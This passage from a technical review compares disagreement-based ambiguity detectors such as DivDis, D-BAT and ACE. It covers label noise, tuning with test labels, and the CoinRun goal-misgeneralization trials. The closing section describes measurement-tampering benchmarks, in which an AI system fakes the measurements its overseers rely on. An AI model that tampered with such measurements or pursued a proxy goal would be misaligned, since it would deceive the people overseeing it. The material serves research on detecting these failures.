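Noise can hide a real conflict between concepts as well as imitate one. The last row, for example, could be a cow on sand in light fog. The heads use different concepts, but the fog makes both predictions uncertain. The concepts conflict as much as on a clear day, yet the mutual information is only an eighth as large. De Jong and colleagues describe the extreme case, which Lisa Wimmer and colleagues first raised in 2023. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to a total that has a maximum, so an input with the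 most aleatoric uncertainty possible can have no epistemic uncertainty.

This mutual information describes a single input and rises when confident heads disagree, whereas the one in the DivDis loss compares two heads' answers across the whole unlabeled set, and training reduces it. Lee and colleagues note that their term resembles a common criterion in active learning, where a program chooses which inputs people should label next, but that they train the heads on it directly. A high value is therefore weaker evidence than in an ordinary ensemble, where disagreement is only a by-product of training.

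### Networks that memorise noise

The decomposition works only if each member's probabilities reflect the noise in the labels. Large networks can instead memorise individual labels, even randomly assigned ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) starts from this long-known result and measures how much information about the noise ends up in a network's predictions. *United We Stand* (2023) describes how test accuracy usually falls late in training as the network memorises the false labels.

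Suppose 30% of the foggy source photographs show camels. If every head has learned this, each gives every foggy photograph a 30% chance of being a camel, so the heads agree and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose each head has instead memorised the foggy source photographs and guesses confidently on new ones, answering "camel" 30% of the time. If the guesses are independent, two heads disagree on $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of new foggy photographs. The detector flags all of these, although no instruction about concepts would help to label them.

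If a single photograph of a cow is mislabeled "camel", heads that have memorised the label all predict "camel" for it, so they agree and the detector misses the error. They may still disagree on similar photographs, because the labels don't determine how far the exception extends. If they do, the detector flags correctly exposed, unambiguous photographs of cows that resemble the mislabeled one.

The pattern of labeling errors can also affect whether the heads disagree. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) measures how far networks trained on noisy labels agree. It distinguishes symmetric noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, from asymmetric noise, where a fixed rule swaps one class for another. Researchers consider asymmetric noise much harder to handle. If a labeler called every cow photographed at dusk a camel, the heads could all learn that rule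 and agree on it.

### Experiments with added label noise

If memorised noise leads to false alarms, adding wrong labels should raise the epistemic part. Toure and Stephens (2026) tested this in *Not Just How Much, But Where* by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random. They used Bayesian networks, which sample many sets of weights from a learned distribution and so behave like an ensemble. When they trained the whole network this way, the epistemic part hardly changed, by at most 0.04% for each 1% change in the aleatoric part.

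With a frozen pretrained network and only a Bayesian final layer, epistemic uncertainty changed by 1.83% for each 1% change in aleatoric uncertainty at the lowest noise level, and by 0.74% at the highest. Toure and Stephens attribute this to the frozen features, which had not been trained to produce useful variation between samples.

De Jong and colleagues report a similar contrast in a February 2026 revision of their paper. They shuffled labels in steps of 10% and measured the correlation between the epistemic part and the resulting loss of accuracy. For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.015, close to the ideal of zero. A correlation this low rules out a steady rise in the epistemic part, but not a rise followed by a fall. For CIFAR-10 ensembles trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.31. They then fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10.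 The epistemic part was very small throughout, and each part had a correlation above 0.9 with the source of uncertainty that the other part is meant to measure, so the two were almost impossible to tell apart.

Ensembles trained from scratch therefore do better than the memorisation argument suggests. But disagreement-based methods do far better on Waterbirds with pretrained networks, and that is the setting where the separation failed. Both papers also report averages over whole test sets, whereas a detector has to be right about individual inputs. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Neither paper used ensembles whose members were trained to disagree.

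Ordinary ensembles can also make the opposite mistake and treat ambiguity as noise. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), epistemic uncertainty fell to almost zero while aleatoric uncertainty stayed large, because the ensemble members had not learned different functions. Such an ensemble would report a cow on sand as noise. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles mainly capture the randomness of training, which need not be related to competing concepts.

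### A dispute over correlated estimates

In the largest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty. Twelve of them produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into two parts. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve, so an image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. They concluded that the formula doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

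De Jong and colleagues object that correlated estimates don't prove this. If noisy images also tend to be unfamiliar, accurate estimates of noise and unfamiliarity must be correlated. The objection is logically sound, but Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated it. Using a related decomposition, they estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of a single ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. So most of the correlation seems to come from the formula and the pretrained networks they used, rather than from the images.

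Combining two separate measures like these is a promising way to tell noise from unfamiliarity. It would help less in detecting ambiguity, since an image of a cow on sand may be neither noisy nor far from the training data.

### Forced disagreement near the class boundary

A loss that rewards disagreement could make this problem worse. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, so this is an inference from how the losses work.

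When a method requires more disagreement than the real concepts produce, the heads must also disagree on other inputs, and they should do so where it raises their loss on the source labels least. For example, half of the foggy source photographs might show cows and half camels. If two heads both start at 50% on these photographs, moving to 80% and 20% adds 0.45 to their combined loss per photograph. On clear photographs of cows on grass, where both heads start by giving the right answer 99% probability, moving to 80% and 20% adds 1.8. Disagreeing on the foggy photographs therefore adds about a quarter as much loss, and it doesn't reduce accuracy, because any answer is right half of the time.

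ACE could strengthen this effect because it amplifies existing disagreements, and small differences between two boundaries show up first on inputs close to both. Where the classes overlap, those inputs include photographs that nobody could label reliably. If training pushes the heads to predict 99% and 1% on a foggy photograph, the photograph's mutual information rises from zero to 0.64 nats, the same as for a cow on sand.

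An earlier finding by Abe and colleagues fits this poorly, because encouraging diversity mostly added disagreement on images that a standard ensemble classified correctly, not on the doubtful ones. However, they trained their networks to differ on the training images, and few of those may be doubtful once the networks have memorised their labels.

### The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds

The original Waterbirds data offer a controlled case of wrong labels. All 4,795 labels are correct for a head that learns the bird, but 240 of them (5%) are wrong for a head that learns the background, because the bird and background in those images don't match. Daniels and colleagues point this out in a footnote.

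They trained each method on these data in two ways. In the first, both heads received the bird labels, as usual. In the second, one head received bird labels and the other background labels, so neither had any wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with heads matched to concepts using test labels. "Worst" is worst-group accuracy on the bird.

| Method | Bird labels only: bird | Background | Worst | Separate labels: bird | Background | Worst |
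|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 |

For DivDis and both versions of ACE, separate labels changed average accuracy on the bird by a point or less. Accuracy on the background rose by 20 points for DivDis and 16 for ACE with the lower bound. The exceptions had therefore mostly lowered accuracy on the background, the concept they contradict. ACE with a bound of 0.5 gained only four points on the background because it had already learned it well from the bird labels. This is the best evidence in the table that a disagreement loss can tolerate errors of this kind.

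D-BAT depended on the labels far more, probably because clean background labels keep its first model from learning a blend. Separate labels raised its average accuracy on the bird by 29 points and cut the spread between runs from 19 points to less than one.

Separate labels also cut DivDis's flagging error rate from at least 18% (worked out earlier) to at most 16%. Removing the label errors is not the only possible cause, because the separate labels also distinguish the two heads on the 240 exceptions, and ambiguous data lack that information.

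The exceptions also make it unclear whether the data are ambiguous at all. If their labels are correct, they rule out the background, because only the bird fits every label. An engineer who expects 5% of the labels to be wrong might dismiss the exceptions as mistakes and conclude that the labelers meant the background. One way to decide is to hide half of the exceptions and train on the rest. If a head then predicts the labels of the hidden ones, they follow a rule and are probably not random mistakes. This test wouldn't catch a labeler who makes the same mistake every time.

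Standard training improves as exceptions become more common. Lee and colleagues varied the number of exceptions in the MNIST-CIFAR source data. With none, standard training identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. When the source data had as many exceptions as the unlabeled set, the two methods were about equally accurate.

### Noise in one feature of the grid

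Lee and colleagues also have evidence that DivDis can find a concept that fits the labels imperfectly. They added noise to the horizontal position of the labeled points on the grid, which put some points on the wrong side of the left–right boundary. The left–right rule therefore made errors on the source data, while the up–down rule still fitted perfectly. DivDis recovered both boundaries anyway.

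This happens because accepting some errors on the labels gives a much lower loss than having both heads follow the up–down rule. If the noise makes the left–right rule wrong on 10% of the source data, a head that follows it with 90% confidence has a classification loss of about 0.33. Two identical heads that follow the up–down rule have no classification loss, but their mutual information of 0.69, multiplied by the weight of 10 that Lee and colleagues used, adds 6.9 to the loss.

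By the same arithmetic, a head that follows the background in Waterbirds incurs a loss of only about 0.20 from the 240 exceptions, so DivDis should be able to find the background there too, but it reached only 72.9%. A large network can instead use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions, or mix the background with features of the bird. In the grid experiment, one rule has no noise, the mix rate is the one that suits DivDis best, and there are only two features to mix. The experiment shows that DivDis can work despite noise in a concept, but it is weak evidence about image datasets where every candidate concept conflicts with some of the labels.

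### Three kinds of uncertain question

Language models make the distinction easier to test, because researchers can write questions that are uncertain for a known reason. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,617 questions in groups of three on the same subject. One question in each group has a single correct answer, which the model may or may not know. Another has several correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" A model can look up the facts for the first kind, give any valid answer to the second, and ask the user for the missing detail in the third.

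One study tested three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and many ways of scoring uncertainty. Of these, consistency methods are the closest to disagreement-based detectors. They sample several answers from one model and measure how much the answers agree. They can mistake a question with many valid answers for an ambiguous one, because the samples differ even though each is right. They can also miss ambiguity when a question lacks a detail, because the model may repeat one reading in every sample. All three models usually answered questions with missing details with apparent confidence instead of asking what the user meant.

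Scores based on probability can also show high uncertainty when a question has several good answers. If eight answers are equally good, each gets a probability of at most 1/8, so even a model that has learned all eight has an uncertainty of at least $\log 8\approx2.1$ for any one of them. For every type of method, scores tracked correctness best when each question had one answer.

Consistency methods had one success when Goloburda and colleagues mixed all three kinds of question: they were often the best at deciding which answers to reject. Asking the model to state its confidence worked well for questions with a missing detail, especially with the larger models. A single score can thus help in deciding when not to trust an answer, but it gives little guidance on what to do next.

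### When the labelers disagree

Mucsányi and colleagues treated the spread of labels that several people gave to each image as its true aleatoric uncertainty. The labels came from ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, two relabeled image collections. On ImageNet, nearly all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the human spread.

People can disagree for reasons other than noise. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "John likes Mary", most people would say that "John doesn't know Mary" is a contradiction. But someone who imagines Mary as a celebrity John admires could reasonably disagree. A majority vote would discard this second reading as an error.

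Drawing on earlier work, they separate three sources of disagreement: ambiguous sentences, unclear guidelines and the behavior of annotators. In one of their examples, a person is halfway to the subway on a bright morning and decides to walk to work instead. Whether it follows that the person wakes up early and decides to walk depends on whether the decision has to come before the journey starts. A clearer guideline could settle this. In other cases, an annotator sees many shared words and wrongly assumes that the sentences agree.

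An unclear guideline is the closest of these to the cow on sand, since people are applying different rules to an input they can all see clearly. If unclear guidelines cause some of the spread in ImageNet-ReaL or CIFAR-10H, a benchmark that counts all of it as noise would penalize a detector for correctly reporting a conflict between concepts. Researchers could check by relabeling the disputed images under a more precise instruction and seeing which disagreements remain. Jayaweera and Dorr note that no established method yet separates ambiguous content from unclear guidelines and annotator behavior.

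## Labels used to tune the method and choose the head

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE would be most useful when nobody has labeled any input on which the concepts conflict, but most of their published scores depend on such labels at some step. Researchers may use the labels to build the unlabeled set, weight the losses, decide when to stop training or choose the head whose accuracy they report. Only some of these uses can change which inputs a detector flags.

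### The chest X-ray result, step by step

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on CXR-14, a large chest X-ray dataset, to see whether one head would learn to recognise a collapsed lung and the other the drain used to treat it. Knowledge of the right answer could have influenced the results at several points.

1. **Unlabeled set.** They sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain and half did not. Someone therefore had to know that drains were the misleading feature, which is what an ambiguity detector should reveal. Balancing also means that a head that follows the drain gives each answer half of the time, as on the benchmarks that suit DivDis best.
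2. **Loss weights.** Both weights were 10, as on several of their other data sets, so there is little sign of special tuning here.
3. **Stopping.** The published algorithm trains until it has converged, with no rule for deciding when that is.
4. **Head.** A person supplied 16 labels to choose the final head, the usual number for DivDis.
5. **Score.** Lee and colleagues used drain annotations again to report results separately for patients with and without a drain.

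For patients with a drain, the area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. For those without one, DivDis gained 0.020, while pseudo-labeling, which trains a single classifier on its own predictions for the unlabeled images, gained only 0.004. Little of DivDis's gain therefore comes from the unlabeled images alone. But this comparison does not show how DivDis would have done with an unbalanced set, because balancing may help a method that looks for disagreement more than one that doesn't.

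### Which uses change the flags

The detector flags inputs on which two trained heads disagree, and these inputs are the same whichever head is more accurate. Labels used only to choose between the trained heads therefore can't change the flags, although they can greatly raise the reported accuracy. Labels used before or during training can affect both the flags and the accuracy.

| Step | Example | Role of the labels | Can it change the flags? |
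|---|---|---|---|
| Building the unlabeled set | Lee and colleagues balance X-rays by drain | Preparing the experiment | Yes |
| Setting the loss weight | Pagliardini and colleagues compare values of α on labeled validation images | Tuning | Yes |
| Setting the training length | Benoit and colleagues compare two lengths for D-BAT by validation accuracy | Tuning | Yes |
| Choosing a head | DivDis uses 16 labels | Open part of the method | No |
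| Assuming the best choice of head | Benoit and colleagues use an oracle | Evaluation only | No |
| Matching heads to concepts | Daniels and colleagues use test labels | Evaluation only | No |

The two evaluation-only uses are reasonable for the questions the researchers asked. Daniels and colleagues wanted to know whether a pair of heads had learned both concepts, regardless of which head learned which. Benoit and colleagues wanted to know whether training had produced any good head. An oracle also makes their negative results stronger. When D-BAT fails at an unsuitable mix rate even with the best head and a weight chosen on labeled images, poor selection can't be the reason. A positive result with an oracle shows only what the method could achieve if someone made the right choice.

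Tuning is harder to judge because the method's stated label requirements leave out the labels used for it. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six or seven values of α on each of their three natural data sets and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over the two models. On Waterbirds, the validation split has the same distribution as the test images, and it supplied both the unlabeled images for training D-BAT and the labeled images for tuning it. Bird and background conflict in about half of the split's images, so an engineer with those labels could have used them to train a classifier on the right concept directly.

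The D-BAT experiment on tumor images is much closer to a fair test. The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals, and the labels used for tuning came from the validation hospital. D-BAT's gain therefore needed no labels from the test hospital, though it did need labels from a hospital outside the training data.

The weight on mutual information also varies widely in the DivDis experiments. Lee and colleagues set it to 10 for most data sets but to 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC, their version of MultiNLI with complete correlation. They don't explain how they chose 1,000. They could have chosen it without deployment labels, since Daniels and colleagues, who tuned DivDis without any, also chose a far larger weight for their version of MultiNLI (64) than for their other data sets (1 to 6).

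Lee and colleagues also reported results for DivDis with and without the label-share term. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 77.5% to 82.4%, but made almost no difference on one version of CelebA-CC.

### An older problem

Research on domain generalization, which trains classifiers to work in domains absent from the training data, ran into this difficulty earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method without a strategy for choosing its settings "remains incomplete", because any such strategy has to assume something about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper accepted tuning on the test domain for methods still in development, provided that researchers disclose it, limit access to the test data and don't compare the results with baselines that weren't tuned on the test domain.

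According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST, a set of digits with misleading colors, disappear when the test environment isn't used for model selection. That paper instead tried tuning on a separate validation environment, which in some experiments had a spurious correlation of intermediate strength. The tumor experiment with D-BAT uses the same approach.

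*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes measuring the leak by selecting a model once with ordinary validation data and once with test labels. The difference in test accuracy shows how much information the test labels may have supplied. This difference shrank with several test domains, since it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

### Whether source accuracy is enough

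Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis can avoid the problem because accuracy on held-out source data is enough to tune it. They trained it on the original Waterbirds with different pairs of loss weights and, for each pair, measured average accuracy on the source data and both average and worst-group accuracy on the target data (the deployment images). The three measures rose and fell together, and the pattern on CelebA was similar.

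They also compared DivDis with earlier methods under two kinds of tuning. One earlier method, JTT (Just Train Twice), trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Data set and method | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
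| CelebA, DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |

DivDis depends far less than JTT does on group labels, meaning labels for both the bird and the background. But on CelebA, its steady 55.0% is well below what JTT achieves with group labels. The right-hand column uses average accuracy on labeled target images, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it doesn't test tuning on source data. They base their claim about source data on the comparison of loss weights.

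Daniels and colleagues object that source accuracy becomes useless when the spurious correlation is complete, since a classifier that uses only the background then scores perfectly. This also follows from the definitions of Lee and colleagues, who note that predictions on source data can't distinguish between two hypotheses that both fit the source distribution almost perfectly.

The two sides are mostly discussing different datasets. In the original Waterbirds, a head that follows the background loses accuracy on the 240 exceptions, so source accuracy gives some information about which concept a head has learned. In Waterbirds-CC, source accuracy doesn't give this information.

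Even with complete correlation, source accuracy can show that the disagreement weight is too high, because a head that guesses, or contradicts the labels to satisfy the disagreement term, will do badly on held-out source images. An engineer could raise the weight until source accuracy starts to fall, then lower it. But source accuracy can't show that the weight is too low. With a weight of zero, DivDis becomes standard training, which fits the source labels of Waterbirds-CC but has a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%. Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds comparison did not include this case, because its mutual information weights started at 1.

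Deciding when to stop training has the same difficulty. On the grid, the two DivDis heads fitted most of the source data before they moved apart, and source loss kept falling while they separated. Waiting for the lowest source loss would therefore have kept the better heads in that experiment, but stopping once source accuracy looked good might not have.

### ACE's label-free criterion

Daniels and colleagues select models by total validation loss, which adds the classification loss on held-out source data to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabeled data. The disagreement loss always has a weight of 1 in this sum, although its weight in training varied from 1 to 8 for ACE. The fixed weight keeps the losses of runs with different training weights on the same scale.

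They compared two possible criteria by measuring how closely each followed the test error on both concepts, using five data sets and three seeds per data set.

| Method | Total validation loss and test error | Source validation loss and test error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfect correlation | Negative correlation |
| DivDis | Depends on the mix rate | No clear correlation |
| D-BAT | Depends on the mix rate | Strong positive correlation |

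The last column supports their objection for DivDis, and for ACE it suggests that choosing the lowest source loss would do harm. ACE's bound rises after every epoch, so later heads may fit the source labels slightly worse but separate the concepts better. For D-BAT, source loss is a good guide, which is close to what Lee and colleagues had claimed for DivDis. Daniels and colleagues left out the grid because they hadn't used early stopping there, so the correlations probably compare stages of the same training runs. If so, they are better evidence about when to stop training than about which loss weight to use.

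A calculation on the earlier set of a hundred photographs, with a mix rate of 0.1, shows why the criteria behave differently. It compares three possible pairs of heads. Confident heads give 99% probability to their answers, and a guessing head gives 50% to each label on every photograph, labeled or not. The table shows each pair's combined source loss and the total after adding each method's disagreement loss.

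| Pair of heads | Source loss | Total, D-BAT | Total, DivDis | Total, ACE with bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.02 | 3.55 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Background and background | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.62 | 9.25 |
| Background and guessing | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 2.11 |

Source loss rules out the guessing head but can't separate the first two pairs. D-BAT's total loss ranks the guessing pair first, because the correct pair has a large penalty for agreeing on the 90 ordinary photographs. It would still do so at a mix rate of 0.5, where the correct pair's total is 1.99. This may help explain why Daniels and colleagues got poor D-BAT results on the original Waterbirds when they used total validation loss. They switched to source accuracy for D-BAT in that experiment, and in their other experiments they used source loss to choose which stage of D-BAT training to keep.

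DivDis's total ranks the correct pair first here only because mutual information has a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, the guessing pair would rank first, as in the earlier calculation. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that a weight of 1 has no clear justification for either older method.

ACE's total favors the correct pair by a wide margin as long as the bound is no higher than the mix rate. But with a bound of 0.5, the correct pair's total rises to 7.41 while the guessing pair's stays at 2.11, so the criterion would select the guessing pair. The criterion also can't detect heads that split on timestamps, for the same reason that validation loss can be misleading about the mix rate. The nearly perfect correlation comes from benchmarks with two prominent concepts and few other easy ways to disagree, so it might be weaker on real deployment data.

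Other label-free criteria carry similar risks. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes methods that score a model on unlabeled data, for example by how uncertain its predictions are, and assume that the score tracks accuracy. A classifier that confidently predicts from the background would score well.

Engineers can also infer the missing group labels automatically, but errors in these labels can lead them to choose a worse model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), choosing by validation accuracy yielded a good model when the experimenters used the true labels for the misleading feature. When they used labels from an automated method called SpRAy, the chosen model generalized poorly, although another top candidate would have done almost as well as the best model chosen with true labels.

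### What a label-free test would require

A fair test would use unlabeled inputs as they arrive in deployment, without balancing them by the concepts in question. Researchers would fix the loss weights, ACE's bound and the stopping rule in advance, or derive them from source labels and unlabeled inputs by a procedure developed on other data sets. They would tune ordinary ensembles and other baselines by the same amount. They would use the test labels only after this, to count how many conflicting inputs the detector missed and how many clear ones it flagged.

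Of the experiments described so far, Daniels and colleagues' comparison of the three methods comes closest. They tuned the loss weights and other training settings without target labels and fixed ACE's two bounds at 0.1 and 0.5. But they chose between ACE's pooled and separate selections according to how balanced each data set was. Source labels give only part of this information. In Waterbirds-CC, for instance, they show 3,498 birds of one kind and 1,057 of the other, but not which kind of conflict will be more common in deployment. The benchmark also measures accuracy on the two concepts, which gives only bounds on the flagging error.

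Researchers could report a result tuned with test labels next to the label-free one. If the two were close, the selection rule would be working well, and any remaining errors would come from the training method or the data. A large gap would mean that the method could find the concepts, but an engineer could not tell which run had found them.

### When a few labels are available

A detector that needs some labels can still save many more. Suppose the concepts conflict on 1% of the inputs in deployment. An engineer who labels inputs at random needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one conflict. If the engineer instead labels inputs that a detector flags, and only one flag in five is a real conflict, 14 labels are enough, which is about a twentieth of the labeling.

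Lee and colleagues have direct evidence of such savings. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, they compared DivDis with two other methods, using the same numbers of labeled target images for each, from 4 to 128. One of these two methods added the labeled images to standard training, and the other used them to refit the last layer of a trained network. DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels than either did with 128. They also gave the other two methods images chosen by group, which requires knowing the misleading feature, but only DivDis trained on the unlabeled images.

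A single classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which inputs to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that a model that has learned a spurious correlation is confidently wrong on inputs that conflict with it. A program that selects inputs where the model is uncertain therefore misses these and selects uncertain inputs that the model already gets right. A Bayesian version of the classifier had the same problem. Two heads that have learned different concepts would disagree on exactly the inputs this program misses.

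A person can sometimes choose a head without any deployment labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, someone who knows that the vehicle matters could pick the right head from Lee and colleagues' Grad-CAM image alone, and six more random images were just as clear. But the digit and the vehicle occupy separate parts of the picture. A heat map would help less in distinguishing a head that uses an animal's shape from one that uses its color.

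The method no longer saves labels if tuning it takes a large labeled sample from deployment, since that sample would already contain labeled conflicts. Using the same few labels to tune the method and choose the head is risky too. Suppose an engineer tries 16 combinations of loss weights with two heads each, and all 32 heads guess on conflicting inputs. If their guesses are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one head gets 12 or more of the same 16 labels right. The engineer should therefore check the chosen head on 16 new labels, where a guessing head would do that well only about 4% of the time.

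## Two trials beyond image classification: CoinRun and measurement tampering

Researchers have tried ACE, with almost no labels from deployment, on two problems from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both problems resemble the cow on sand. In one, a game-playing agent learns a goal that matches the right one only during training. In the other, a model has to tell real successes from faked ones.

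### A coin that always lies at the right

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and must collect a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on these levels, so the two goals have a complete spurious correlation. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agents still played well but pursued the wrong goal.

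More varied training largely prevents this failure. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins anywhere. Both changes give the agent true rewards in levels where the two goals differ.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, gave their ACE agent no rewards in such levels. The experiment had five steps.

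1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, which showed it which situations earned a reward. Each situation consisted of the last two images of the game and a gray bar encoding the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each.
3. ACE compared the old and new situations and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
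4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the fourth step and maximized the average of the two hypotheses.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
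| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

Moving right collects many coins by accident, so the first row is the baseline. The standard agent scored 3.6 points above it, perhaps only by avoiding hazards, while the ACE agent scored 16.2 points above it. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and then jumped endlessly against the right wall, whereas the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

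The test used 50,000 levels, so the random choice of levels would shift a score by only about 0.2 points. But the paper gives a single score per agent, so the effect of luck in training is unknown. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of those misses came from a poor reward hypothesis and how many from poor play.

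The 50 levels supplied at most 2,500 situations. Suppose the exploring agent touched the coin as often as random moves to the right do, always within the first 50 steps, and each touch produced one conflicting input. Then about 28 of the 2,500 situations (1.1%) would show a coin collected away from the right end. Arrivals at the right end without the coin would add some more conflicting inputs. The mix rate was therefore probably very low, far from the rates that suit DivDis or D-BAT. The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and gives no loss function, so outsiders can't check how that version handled such rare conflicts or whether it matches the algorithm published in 2025. Kahn (2023) reports in a *Fortune* article about the trial that Stuart Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples.

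### One answer from a person

The new levels couldn't show which goal was right, since both goals fit every reward the agent had received. Kahn describes ACE as testing which goal best explains the new data, but in the published experiment a person chose the goal. Armstrong and colleagues leave automatic selection to later papers.

One answer was enough because there were two candidates and one was right. Four yes-or-no answers might be enough to choose among sixteen candidates, so the human effort need not grow much. It is harder to produce a set of candidates that includes the intended goal.

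The prudent agent achieved about three fifths of ACE's gain without needing an answer. Averaging works here because an agent can often reach both the coin and the right end in the same level. Averaging wouldn't help a classifier that has to label a cow on sand as either a cow or a camel.

The trial also measured coins collected, not which situations the two hypotheses disagreed about. They might also have disagreed about monsters or unusual backgrounds, with little effect on the score. The trial is therefore evidence that ACE can find a useful second goal, but it doesn't measure how well ACE detects ambiguity.

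### Games with more than two goals

Even CoinRun has a third candidate goal, "go to the wall", because a tall wall stands at the right end of every level. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favored "go right" over "go to the wall" as the explanation of the agent's moves, but the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", so ACE's other hypothesis could have been either. This ambiguity did no harm, because neither was the intended goal.

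Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game with many more candidates. They trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then tested them in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had consistent preferences of varying strength. An agent could value crosses a lot, red things a little, and other objects slightly less.

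Training history also mattered, since agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second had none of them. Suppose an agent learns to reach a blue ring and then a red cross. The goals "reach anything red or blue" and "reach any object" both fit all the rewards from the two stages, as do many others. A person's choice between an image of a red ring and one of a blue cross would resolve only a small part of this ambiguity.

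It is also hard to guess which candidates matter. Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than color, but color had more influence in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither study used disagreement training, and no published trial appears to have run ACE on a game like these.

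A later CoinRun study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), suggests a further obstacle. In it, a standard agent could ask a better one for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the right wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better. Trinh and colleagues then trained policies directly on levels with moved coins to decide when to ask for help. A policy that received the game images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received the agent's internal features asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without (13.4%).

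They conclude that the agent's features don't seem to represent the coin at all. If so, no head built on those features could learn to seek it. ACE avoided this problem by working from the game images.

### Real and faked measurements

When people can't observe an outcome directly, they rely on measurements, and an AI system might learn to tamper with these instead of doing its task. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing detectors of such tampering. Each text has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted set but may not in the untrusted set, where the detector has to learn without seeing the true outcomes.

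"Diamond in a Vault" consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber alter a vault that starts with a diamond inside. The three measurements are of the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has overwritten the other two measurements, so all three indicate a diamond. In "Generated Stories", GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analyzing the transactions. GPT-4 also judged the true outcome.

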